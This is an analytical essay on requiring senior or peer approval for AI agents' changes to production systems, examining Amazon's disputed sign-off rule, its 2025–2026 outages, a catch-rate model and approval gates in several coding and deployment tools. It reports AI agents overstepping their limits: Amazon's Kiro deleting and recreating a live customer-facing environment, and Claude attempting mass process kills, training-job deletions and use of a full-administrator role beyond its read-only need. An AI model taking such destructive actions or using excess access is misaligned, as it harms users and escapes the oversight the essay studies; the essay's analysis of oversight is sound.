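# Senior-engineer sign-off on AI agents' changes to production systems

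## What a sign-off rule for AI agents requires

Senior sign-off is a rule that a named, more experienced engineer must approve a change to a production system before the change takes effect. A production system is the software and infrastructure that users or customers depend on now, as opposed to a test copy. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing code. Software engineers checked one another's changes long before AI agents began to propose them. The best-known version of the rule concerns Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive there wanted senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but whether the rule exists is still disputed.

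An action is one command or tool call. A change is the whole set of edits submitted for release. An agent may take hundreds of actions to produce one change. It may also take an action that alters a live system directly, without anyone submitting a change.

### How a change reaches production

An engineer edits a copy of the code and proposes the edits to colleagues, usually through a pull request. This is a page on a hosting service such as GitHub that shows the old and new code side by side (the "diff"), where engineers discuss the edits and merge them into the main version. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, distinguish five roles of a pull request: it groups edits for integration, lets people review them, records the reasons for them, records who proposed and approved them, and gives outsiders a way to contribute. In code review, a colleague reads the diff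 before the merge. Deployment means installing the merged version on the machines that serve users.

AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud-computing division, described how it releases changes in comments to the US standards agency NIST. A member of the team that runs the service must approve every change before it merges, and the release software, called the pipeline, blocks any change without that approval. The pipeline then compiles the code, runs small tests on isolated pieces, and installs the result in a series of pre-production environments, the last of which resembles production as closely as possible. The change then goes through a staged rollout, reaching more machines or users only if nothing breaks. It goes first to "one box" that serves at most about a tenth of a region's requests, then to a quiet region, then a busy one, then many at once. The pipeline waits at least an hour after the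 one box and at least 12 hours after the first region, with alarms set on error rates and delays. If an alarm goes off, the pipeline performs a rollback, reinstalling the previous version, often before the on-call engineer has started to investigate. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

Code review is the last step in this sequence that requires a person's approval, so AWS expects reviewers to check that the code is correct and has enough tests, that monitoring would show a failure, and that a rollback would work. The later stages limit the damage from faults that reviewers and tests miss, so a stricter review rule prevents an outage only when it stops a fault that those stages would have let through. A fault that deletes customer records is one example, because rolling back the software does not restore them.

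AWS provides a precedent for senior approval that is unrelated to AI. When a team needs to release an urgent fix faster than the usual waiting times allow, it must first discuss the change, its urgency and its risk with the organisation's Principal Engineers, who are very experienced developers specialising in operational safety. AWS calls these cases extremely rare. The senior review compensates for deliberately shortening the waiting times that normally serve as a safeguard, and it covers only a few very small changes. A sign-off rule for agents would require the same scarce engineers to review everyday work.

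### What an agent alters

Writing code was seldom the slow part of releasing it. AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery* describes an internal study, more than a decade old, which found that code took 16 days on average to get from submission to production. Almost 14 days were spent waiting for people to start builds, deployments and tests, while writing the code took about a day and a half. Pipelines removed much of the waiting, and the leading pilot team cut its time from submission to production by 90 per cent. Agents now shorten the writing too, so human reading is the step that has not become faster.

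Faster coding produces more changes to review. Treude and Baltes cite GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share examined by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The rate at which engineers later reverted changes stayed flat, which offers some reassurance, but that rate misses faults that engineers fixed in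 other ways, and the company is hardly typical because it gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools.

Agents can also bypass the path. Writing for Cursor, which makes a coding agent, Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that agents on a developer's own machine often run near passwords and have access to production systems. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another case, it needed read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both. Neither was a change in the sense above, and neither would have produced a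 diff for a colleague to review.

How much an agent can change in a production system depends more on its permissions than on its intelligence. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a combination of the model, the software that gives it tools and enforces limits, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that grants it authority. That authority ranges from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to making changes directly. The same model can be given any of these levels of authority, so a company that adopts a sign-off rule is partly deciding which credentials to give its agents.

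### Three rules under one name

Public discussion of "human approval" runs together three rules that demand quite different work from the reviewer.

A rule that requires approval of every action makes the agent stop before each command and wait for a yes. The reviewer has to know the state of the system and what the agent is trying to do to judge whether the command is safe at that moment, then judge again a minute later. This can stop a deletion before it happens, but it is poorly suited to catching faults that arise from a combination of commands. Zhu and Cai note that a series of individually permissible calls can add up to an impermissible result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval this way by default. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the prompts on most of its plans with an automated check that blocks risky commands, but it still advises people to review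 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Requiring approval of every change is the usual code-review rule. The reviewer reads the finished set of edits at a chosen time and decides whether all of it should go live, but any commands the agent ran along the way have already taken effect. According to Anthropic, users reject 3 per cent of single permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, which may mean that people engage more with larger units of work. The comparison is loose, because most single commands are harmless and people may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Still, a plan more often contains something a reader could disagree with than a single command does.

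Unlike ordinary code review, the rule reported at Amazon applies only to AI-assisted changes made by engineers below a certain grade, and only a senior engineer can approve them. The reviewer must judge code that AI wrote in whole or in part, and the engineer who made the change may not be able to explain all of it. The rule is based on the assumption that experience makes people better at finding faults in such code.

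Both conditions are awkward to apply. The company has to know which changes are AI-assisted, and once most of them are, that condition excludes very little. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the firm's "created by AI" label by the spring of 2026. The rule then depends almost entirely on the author's grade. Yet AI tools raised the output of senior engineers there by about 42 per cent, against 27 per cent for the most junior tier, though the difference was not statistically significant. A rule aimed at junior staff would leave senior engineers' AI-written code to ordinary review. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to an agent that starts work by itself in response to an alarm, unless the company decides in advance who counts as the author of the change.

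### Approving beforehand and stepping in afterwards

All three rules require a human decision before the agent's change takes effect. The alternative is to let the agent run while someone watches who can interrupt it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count both as human oversight, which they use to mean any mechanism by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

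Practice has moved from approving each action towards monitoring the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, and argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

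The reasons people gave for interrupting weaken that reading for outages. The most common were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent) and because the agent was slow or excessive (17 per cent). These people were mostly steering a piece of work, which is weak evidence that they would catch a destructive command in time. Interruption also works only when harm unfolds more slowly than a person can react. Errors that rise gradually during a staged rollout are slow enough, but an automatic alarm can catch them without anyone watching. A command that drops a database does its damage too quickly for anyone to step in, so the case for requiring approval before irreversible actions is strong. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

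### The causal claim

The claim that senior sign-off prevents outages is really four claims in a row. The harmful change must reach the gate, the reviewer must have time to examine it, the reviewer must recognise the fault, and the reviewer must be free to refuse. The catch rate is the share of harmful changes that a reviewer stops, and it can be written as a product:

catch rate = *g* × *t* × *r* × *f*

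Here *g* is the share of harmful changes that reach the gate, *t* the share of those that get enough of a reviewer's time, *r* the share of those in which the reviewer sees the fault, and *f* the share of recognised faults that end in a refusal. Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. The terms also affect one another. Sending more changes through the gate raises *g* but, with the same staff, lowers *t*.

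Whether a change reaches the gate depends partly on habit. Among the public GitHub repositories with agent-written pull requests in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share that merged all of those pull requests without review fell from 34 per cent in May 2025 to 13 per cent in February 2026. Public repositories are a poor guide to practice at companies with paying customers, though. A gate that guards only merges does not cover actions that an agent takes directly on live infrastructure, so *g* is zero for those actions.

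Practitioners complain most about a lack of time for review. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents from companies, project maintainers and individual developers about the pressure agents put on pull requests, and 35 of the documents mentioned a shortage of review capacity. Vendors wrote 22 of the 50, and some of those vendors sell review tools, so the count shows what people are talking about, not how common the shortage is. The study by He and colleagues provides firmer evidence, but only for one company, where the load per reviewer doubled.

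A recorded approval is weak evidence that the reviewer would have recognized a problem with the change. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents trusted the agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer who works this way adds nothing to the checks the pipeline has already run.

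A reviewer's freedom to refuse a change depends on their position in the organisation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit when its output is approved, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The company with the doubling target measured merged pull requests, so every refusal there reduced a colleague's count. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with a written comment stayed at about three a month. Reluctance to refuse would produce that pattern, but so would haste or a run of good changes.

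### An illustrative team

At a hypothetical company, agents propose 240 changes a week. Twelve are harmful, meaning they would damage the service or its data if nothing stopped them. Ten senior engineers can each spend ten hours a week on review, and each change needs approval from one of them.

A volume of 240 changes a week is realistic. He and colleagues recorded 44.3 pull requests per developer per month in April 2026, so about two dozen developers would produce that many. The 12 harmful changes are a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, not a measured figure. The team has 100 hours of senior time a week, or 25 minutes per change, which must cover reading the diff, understanding its purpose, checking the tests, questioning whoever is responsible, and reviewing any corrections. If the work is spread evenly, each senior engineer handles 24 changes a week, of which slightly more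 than one is harmful on average.

If each of the four terms in the product is 0.9, which would be good performance at every step, the catch rate is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The seniors then stop about eight of the 12 harmful changes each week, and the other four go live unless the tests or the staged rollout catch them. If the reviewers feel able to refuse only half of the faults they recognise, and the other three terms stay at 0.9, they stop between four and five.

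## The Amazon outages and the disputed sign-off rule

The sign-off rule reported at Amazon followed several outages between December 2025 and March 2026. Public information about the outages comes from anonymous employees, internal documents that reporters saw, and Amazon's statements. Amazon contradicts the press on some points and describes the same facts differently on others. The December incident happened at AWS, the cloud business. The March outages hit the retail business, and the reported rule concerned engineers there.

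### The Kiro incident

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. Four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025, AWS engineers allowed Kiro to change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software, its settings and its supporting resources, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's February 2026 report. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two outages in which engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

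Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also called AI's involvement a coincidence and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

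These accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, and it calls the interruption brief without giving a different duration. A badly configured role made the deletion possible and the agent decided to delete; the accounts differ over which to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show how often a person fixing a cost-reporting service would choose to delete it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not say it had compared the rates.

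The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally require it. Amazon replied that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action and that users configure which actions it may take. That prompt goes to the person running the agent, so it does not bring in a second reviewer. Amazon did not say whether the engineer had switched the prompts off or had approved the deletion.

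AWS then introduced staff training and what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access". This approval rule has the strongest evidence of any in the Amazon case, because the company announced it. It requires a peer's review and doesn't mention seniority. Its scope is unclear, and The Stack, a technology news site, remarked that Amazon had not specified whether it meant production access for an agent. If a colleague reviews only the granting of access, the review might have exposed the misconfigured role, but an agent with a properly approved role could still delete whatever that role allowed. If a colleague must approve each use of the access, the deletion itself would have needed approval.

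The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards afterwards is hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation of user error. That criticism is weak, since having a second person review changes is a standard defence against human mistakes too. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but that denial covered only AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The Financial Times had linked that event to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools.

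### The retail outages of March 2026

Roytburg (2026), citing the Financial Times, wrote in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week. Business Insider obtained internal documents with figures for two of them.

On Monday 2 March, customers in several countries saw wrong delivery times when they put items in their carts. According to a reposted passage from the Business Insider report *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, the incident caused nearly 120,000 lost orders and roughly 1.6 million website errors. An internal review named Amazon Q as "one of the primary contributors". The fullest second-hand account of the documents is on openclawai-io.pages.dev, a blog for users of the AI agent OpenClaw. It quotes the review as warning that using generative AI in "control plane operations" would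 expose places without guardrails faster. A control plane is the software that configures and manages other systems, so a mistake there can spread to all of them.

The larger outage came on Thursday 5 March. Transport Topics' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers*, a Bloomberg report from the same day, says that error pages replaced product listings and checkout, and that complaints spiked at about 2 p.m. New York time. The disruption lasted nearly six hours, and Amazon attributed it to an erroneous "software code deployment". North American orders fell by 99 per cent, a loss of about 6.3 million orders, according to AllMind AI's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the Business Insider report.

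The OpenClaw blog gives a more specific cause than Amazon does. It says someone changed a production system's settings without going through Modeled Change Management, the company's formal process for documenting and approving changes. The internal review found that a "single authorized operator" could make such a far-reaching change, and that no automated check tested it first. The reported findings do not attribute any part of this outage to an AI tool.

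All the order figures come from one Business Insider report, so the summaries that repeat them are not independent confirmation. Bloomberg's story confirms the outage on 5 March but not its size. The number of "lost orders" is presumably an estimate of the gap between expected and actual orders, and some customers may have come back later to buy. The evidence for the cause of the 5 March outage is weaker, because the blog mixes quotations with its own commentary. For example, it claims that the AI-assisted changes of 2 March seemed routine enough to skip full review, but quotes no document to support this.

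Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, describing a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025. Some involved changes with a high blast radius, meaning that a fault could reach much of the system and many users. Others corrupted data that took hours to repair. Treadwell also traced some failures to teams that lacked or bypassed basic controls, such as requiring two people to authorise code changes.

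### Treadwell's briefing note

Treadwell devoted the weekly retail technology meeting on Tuesday 10 March to the outages and asked staff to attend, although the meeting is normally optional. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics. The note also listed, as a contributing factor, new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. According to the newspaper, Treadwell added that junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes. The article also reported engineers' complaints that job cuts had increased the number of urgent incidents, a link Amazon disputes.

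Someone removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. Roytburg attributes this report to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, credits CNBC with reporting the deletion and says that both outlets saw the original wording. The edit may have corrected a premature diagnosis, or it may have been meant to keep an embarrassing phrase from spreading. The deletion alone does not show which of these happened, or that the original wording was right.

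Amazon then published a second rebuttal, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. (Roytburg, quoting the statement on 12 March, has "an agent" where the version on Amazon's site has "an AI tool".) Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

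Amazon did not give the date of the incident with the wiki. It was probably the 2 March outage, the only incident for which the reported documents name an AI tool. If so, the internal review listed Amazon Q as one of the primary contributors to an outage whose cause Amazon publicly called "unrelated to AI". Amazon reasons that its systems let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have, which may well explain the scale of the damage. But the error began with false advice from an AI tool, so "unrelated" is too strong.

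### Whether the rule exists

In the same statement, Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, the company told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. This contradicts the rule as the Financial Times reported it.

The newspaper quoted other parts of Treadwell's note directly but paraphrased his sentence about sign-off, so he might have been announcing a rule, proposing one for discussion or describing what some teams already did. The proposal could also have disappeared before or during the meeting, as the reference to generative AI did. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims but does not list the corrections. The evidence supports the conclusion that a senior executive's note mentioned senior sign-off,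 but no one has shown that Amazon ever enforced it.

Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, noticed that Amazon had issued two public rebuttals in three weeks, whereas an ordinary AWS outage gets a terse entry on a status page. Quinn concludes that Amazon fears being seen to have outages caused by AI. That is a reason to read Amazon's wording closely, but the rebuttals may still be true even if Quinn is right.

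Some of the press coverage made the opposite mistake and blamed AI for too much. The headline of Roytburg's article blames the wiki advice for crashing the retail website, but the article's main example is the six-hour outage, for which no reported document blames AI. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* opens with the same outage as a warning about using AI in production. A viral post reproduced in Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* went further and merged Kiro's deletion in December with the orders lost on 5 March. These incidents, which are combined in the story that an AI agent made Amazon lose 6.3 million orders, happened almost three months apart in different parts of the company.

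### The 90-day reset

Business Insider also reported a set of temporary controls, which appear to be what Amazon actually adopted in March. Treadwell called them "controlled friction". They covered about 335 systems that Amazon classes as Tier-1, meaning their failure directly affects customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives ordering and payments as examples. The OpenClaw blog reports that each of the chosen systems had been involved in several incidents affecting orders since the previous year.

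Under the reset, two people had to review each code change before deployment, and engineers had to document their changes in Modeled Change Management. Automated checks were to enforce the company's central reliability rules. The owners of the systems, together with directors and vice-presidents, had to audit all changes to production code in their organisations. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* also reports this audit requirement.

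In these accounts, the reset applied to systems chosen by how much harm a failure would do. Nothing in them makes it depend on whether AI helped write a change, or requires either reviewer to be senior. This could reconcile the reporting with Amazon's denial, because a review requirement that applies to everyone is not a requirement "for engineers working with AI tools". And if two-person authorisation was already policy, enforcing it was arguably not new.

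It is less certain how much extra review the reset required. Briefly's extracts refer to two people authorising a change, while NDTV reports that engineers must get two reviews. The reset mostly enforced ordinary code review if the change's author counts as one of the two people, but it doubled the review work if both reviewers must be other people. Treadwell's complaint that teams had lacked or bypassed the existing requirement makes the first interpretation somewhat more likely. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, but a stricter policy would not by itself fix such a failure.

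The controls also differ in timing. An audit finds a skipped review after the change is live, so it can correct a team's habits but cannot prevent an outage the change causes. An automated check can block the change before it is deployed. Treadwell presented the added friction, including extra human review, as temporary and promised "more durable solutions including both deterministic and agentic safeguards". Deterministic safeguards are fixed rules that give the same answer every time, while agentic ones use AI to examine a change.

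The 90 days, counted from the meeting on 10 March, ended on 8 June. Amazon does not appear to have published any results or said whether it kept, extended or dropped the controls. Later in June, its top security engineer publicly criticised reliance on human approval, according to *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026). Even if outages fell during the reset, the cause would be hard to identify, because Amazon introduced reviewers, documentation, automated checks and audits together, and teams usually take more care after a bad week.

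### The October guideline

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers about a revised description of their role. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, writes that AI will be at the centre of software engineering and urges engineers to adopt it as soon as possible. The revised description focuses on results for customers, the business and the team, because any definition of good practice with AI would soon be outdated.

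The memo affects review mainly through its criticism of how Amazon has measured engineers. Terkowitz, a vice-president in the retail business, writes that Amazon has at times judged them by their use of AI tools and by counts of code changes and reviews. Terkowitz calls these measures "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warns that they can do harm when managers turn them into targets. In a recent example, employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial internal leaderboard, which Amazon closed in May (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*).

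Amazon has not given up the measures, however. Terkowitz writes that they correlate well with useful output, and that engineers and managers may use them "with care and judgement" when they think about careers and performance. Any count of changes discourages reviewers from refusing them, and a count of reviews also rewards short reviews. Under the memo, managers are to look closely at the heaviest users of AI and ask whether their results justify the usage. Asking the same question about the changes those engineers approve would help reviewers more.

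According to Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, managers should also have completed production work with AI themselves and be able to describe one task where it helped and one where it did not. This experience might make them more willing to back an engineer who rejects a plausible but faulty change. The summary does not mention a review or sign-off rule, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because a description of an engineer's role is unlikely to explain how changes get approved.

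### Testing the rule against each incident

The reported rule would not have covered the Kiro incident, which took place in AWS three months earlier. If AWS had already had the same rule, it would have applied only if the engineer was junior or mid-level, and Amazon has not given the engineer's grade. The rule would also have had to cover commands run on a live system, since Kiro could delete the environment without submitting code for review.

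If the deletion had gone to a reviewer, the reviewer would have had a good chance of stopping it. A request to delete an environment that customers are using is alarming, provided the reviewer can tell that it is the live one. A colleague at the same grade would probably have stopped it as readily as a senior engineer. Least privilege, which means giving a person or agent only the permissions its task needs, would have prevented the deletion without a reviewer. Amazon itself diagnosed a misconfigured role, which points to that remedy first.

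Whether a sign-off rule would have covered the 2 March change depends on what counts as AI-assisted. Amazon says that no AI-written code was involved, so a rule triggered by AI authorship would have missed the change. A rule triggered by any use of AI should have included it, but only if the engineer disclosed having taken advice from a tool. Software can label code that an agent submits, but it cannot easily identify an idea that an engineer read in a chat window and then typed in by hand. A definition broad enough to include such cases would send a great many changes to senior engineers, because Amazon had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use of Kiro, according to Engadget.

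Seniority is most likely to have mattered in this incident, out of the three. An engineer who has worked on a system for years may know that a wiki page is out of date, which a newcomer couldn't tell from the code. The senior engineer would still have to notice that the change relied on the old information. Asking where the assumption came from might have exposed the error, but a reviewer who only checked that the code did what its author intended could easily have approved it. Amazon's statement that the error had a broader impact than it should have also suggests limiting how far any single change can spread, which wouldn't depend on a reviewer's insight.

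The 5 March outage falls outside the rule, since no one has reported that AI assisted the change. Amazon lost about 6.42 million orders in the two outages with published figures, 98 per cent of them on 5 March. A senior reviewer who caught every AI-assisted fault that week would therefore have prevented at most 2 per cent of the known losses. One week is too little to predict future losses from, and a later AI-assisted change could do far more damage. But the week does show that a review rule limited to AI-assisted changes can miss the cause of most of the losses.

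Requiring sign-off for every change would have covered the configuration change on paper. But according to the OpenClaw blog, Amazon already had an approval process for it, and the operator didn't use it. Another rule that the operator could also skip would have added nothing. A reviewer, senior or not, would have had a chance to stop the change only if the production system rejected changes without approval. Even then, the reviewer would have needed to foresee that a change in settings would stop orders across North America.

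## How an approval gate works and where it fails to apply

An approval gate is a technical mechanism that blocks an action or change until an authorised person approves it. Without one, a sign-off rule works only if everyone remembers to follow it. The gate also affects how many faults reviewers recognise, because they mostly judge what it shows them.

### From proposal to log

The agent first submits a proposal instead of acting. For code, this is usually a pull request. For operations on a running system, DevToCash's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Gates for DevOps AI Agents* (2026), a tutorial on a trade blog, recommends a form with fixed fields for the type of action, its target and the reason. The agent can choose from only three types of action, all of which engineers can undo: changing the number of running copies of a program, restarting it, or returning it to an earlier version. Software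 can also reject a forbidden proposal before a reviewer sees it, which is much harder when the agent submits a free-text command.

A rule then determines who must approve the proposal, using facts that the software can check. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository can require approval from a code owner, the person or team responsible for particular files. No branch setting refers to an engineer's seniority or to the use of AI. A company could require senior sign-off by making a team of senior engineers the code owner of certain files, but the rule would then apply to any change to those files, whether or not AI had helped.

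The reviewer needs to see how the proposed change would affect the system in its current state. Software other than the agent should work this out, because an agent that has misunderstood a task will describe the effect it intended. Zhu and Cai apply the same principle after the change. They recommend comparing the system's observed state with the objective instead of asking the model whether it succeeded.

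Each approval should cover one exact version of the proposal. DevToCash attaches a signed token that names the action, works only once and expires after five minutes, so nobody can apply an old approval to a system that has since changed. However, the published code creates the token before the proposal appears in the reviewer's chat window. The signature therefore shows that the action is unaltered but not that a person agreed to it, and the five minutes include the reviewer's reading time. It would be better to sign the token after the approval, include the approver's name and start the five minutes then.

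A separate component holds the credentials for the production system and carries out the approved action. The agent has no credentials for that system. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a similar separation, in which a deployment job cannot read the passwords and keys for a protected environment until a reviewer approves the job. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a general version, in which a layer of software between agents and their tools enforces the limits without relying on agents to restrain themselves. A prototype of selected parts shows that the design can run, but not how many outages it would prevent.

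Finally, a log records who asked for the change, which agent proposed it, who approved it and what happened. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can log every decision to allow or deny an action, and whether the decision came from a user or from the configuration. Teams have to switch this logging on, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Anyone counting approvals needs to know the source of each decision, because no human reviewed actions that a saved rule allowed. OpenAI uses these logs when a monitoring tool reports something suspicious on a machine running Codex. An AI system first examines the original request, the agent's activity and the approval decisions, then passes its analysis to the security team.

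### A one-line edit that deletes a database

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, lets engineers describe servers, databases and networks in text files. It compares those files with what already exists and produces a plan listing what it would create, change or destroy. It makes those changes only when someone applies the plan.

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a database on Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service, and asks an agent to encrypt it. The agent adds one line to the database's description:

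`storage_encrypted = true`

In the pull request, the reviewer sees that single added line, which looks like a routine security improvement. The agent's summary might read: "Turns on encryption for the customer database. No application changes needed." Both sentences would be defensible, since AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* also tells customers that their applications need no modification to use encryption. The abridged plan looks quite different:

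```
# aws_db_instance.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "customers" {
    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
  }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means Terraform will destroy the database and then create a new one. AWS can encrypt an RDS database only when it is created, so Terraform cannot encrypt the existing one. The new database will be encrypted but empty unless the files also specify a backup to restore from.

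This happened to a user of HashiCorp's forum, who added the same line and found that Terraform planned to destroy the database (*Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*). The user had already set `prevent_destroy`, which makes Terraform stop with an error when a plan would delete the resource, so the database was protected without a reviewer.

The plan leaves out some information a reviewer needs. The forum user's file also contained `skip_final_snapshot = true`, which tells AWS not to save a last copy of the database before deleting it. That setting was four lines below the new one, so a diff would probably have omitted it, since diffs usually show three lines of context. Terraform's plans can also hide unchanged settings, as the sample output in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* does. AWS warns that replacing a database through CloudFormation, its own equivalent of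 Terraform, deletes the database's automated backups, and that the data is lost unless someone has made a manual copy.

A reviewer who knows RDS would refuse the change and ask for the route AWS recommends, which is to copy the database, encrypt the copy and restore a new database from it. The reviewer would also ask what happens to orders that arrive after the copy is made. Experience helps here, although "1 to destroy" in the last line should alarm any engineer who reads that far.

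Reading the code more carefully would not always reveal the problem. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, another forum user reports that after a minor change that did not touch the database, the plan showed Terraform destroying and recreating it. The only clue was that the files specified encryption, while the database came from an unencrypted backup. The user found this in a development system, days before a planned production release. HashiCorp attributes such surprises to differences between the files, the live infrastructure and Terraform's records, but a diff shows only the files.

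### Comparing the tools

Companies can put an approval gate at several points between an agent and a production system. Who reviews the change and what they see depend on where the gate is.

| Gate | What the reviewer approves | Who can approve | Gap to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in a coding agent | One command, or a family of similar commands | The person running the agent | No second person takes part |
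| Protected branch | The diff in a pull request | Someone with write permission, or a code owner | Administrators can skip the rule by default |
| Infrastructure plan | A list of things to create, change or destroy | Often the person who ran Terraform | People can confirm their own plans |
| Step in a deployment pipeline | A job that releases a particular version | Any one of up to six listed people or teams | People can approve jobs they started, unless administrators forbid it |
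| Multi-party approval in a cloud account | One operation from a protected list | Several members of a named group | Operations outside the list need no approval |

Claude Code's prompt shows a command for the person to approve or reject. The person can also turn off the prompt for similar commands, and Anthropic explains that this choice can apply to future sessions, so one approval may cover commands that the agent has not yet written. In the database example, the prompt would show `terraform apply "tfplan"`, which carries out a saved plan without further confirmation. The command does not include the database's name, and people cannot read the saved file without converting it, so someone who had not read the plan beforehand could not tell from the prompt what changes they were approving.

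Claude Code enforces its permission rules outside the model, so the agent's instructions cannot expand its permissions. A company can also require an approval prompt for particular commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, these prompts still appear when an automated check has replaced the routine ones.

Codex combines approval with a sandbox, which limits what the agent can do on the machine. The sandbox blocks network access by default, and the agent has to ask before running a command that needs it. A developer gets a prompt before Codex connects to a remote production system, unless someone has loosened the settings. Codex also always asks before using a connected tool for an action that the tool's maker has labelled destructive, but this depends on the label being correct. OpenAI lets users send approval requests to a second AI agent instead of answering them. If that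 agent fails or times out, the action does not run.

GitHub adds an approval gate before code review for changes by Copilot, its coding agent. Automated workflows, which often include the tests, don't run until a person approves them, because they may have access to passwords. This delays the test results. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators accept the risk and skip the approval.

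Terraform's prompt accepts only a typed "yes", and Terraform locks its records so that another run cannot interfere. HashiCorp says the hosted version pauses each run for confirmation unless the company has turned on automatic application. In a deployment pipeline, a listed reviewer approves or rejects a waiting job and can leave a comment. GitHub marks the workflow as failed if the reviewer rejects the job.

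These gates work best together. For the database, the pipeline should save the plan, show it to a senior engineer at the deployment step, and then apply that same saved plan. A reviewer who sees only that a job called "deploy" is waiting can judge whether this is a good time for a release, but can't tell what the release will do.

With multi-party approval, the cloud provider refuses a protected operation until enough members of a designated group agree. The check happens at the cloud account, so it still applies if someone bypasses the company's pipeline. Gathering several people takes time, so this method suits rare and drastic operations, such as deleting backups, but is a poor fit for everyday changes.

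### The person who asked for the change

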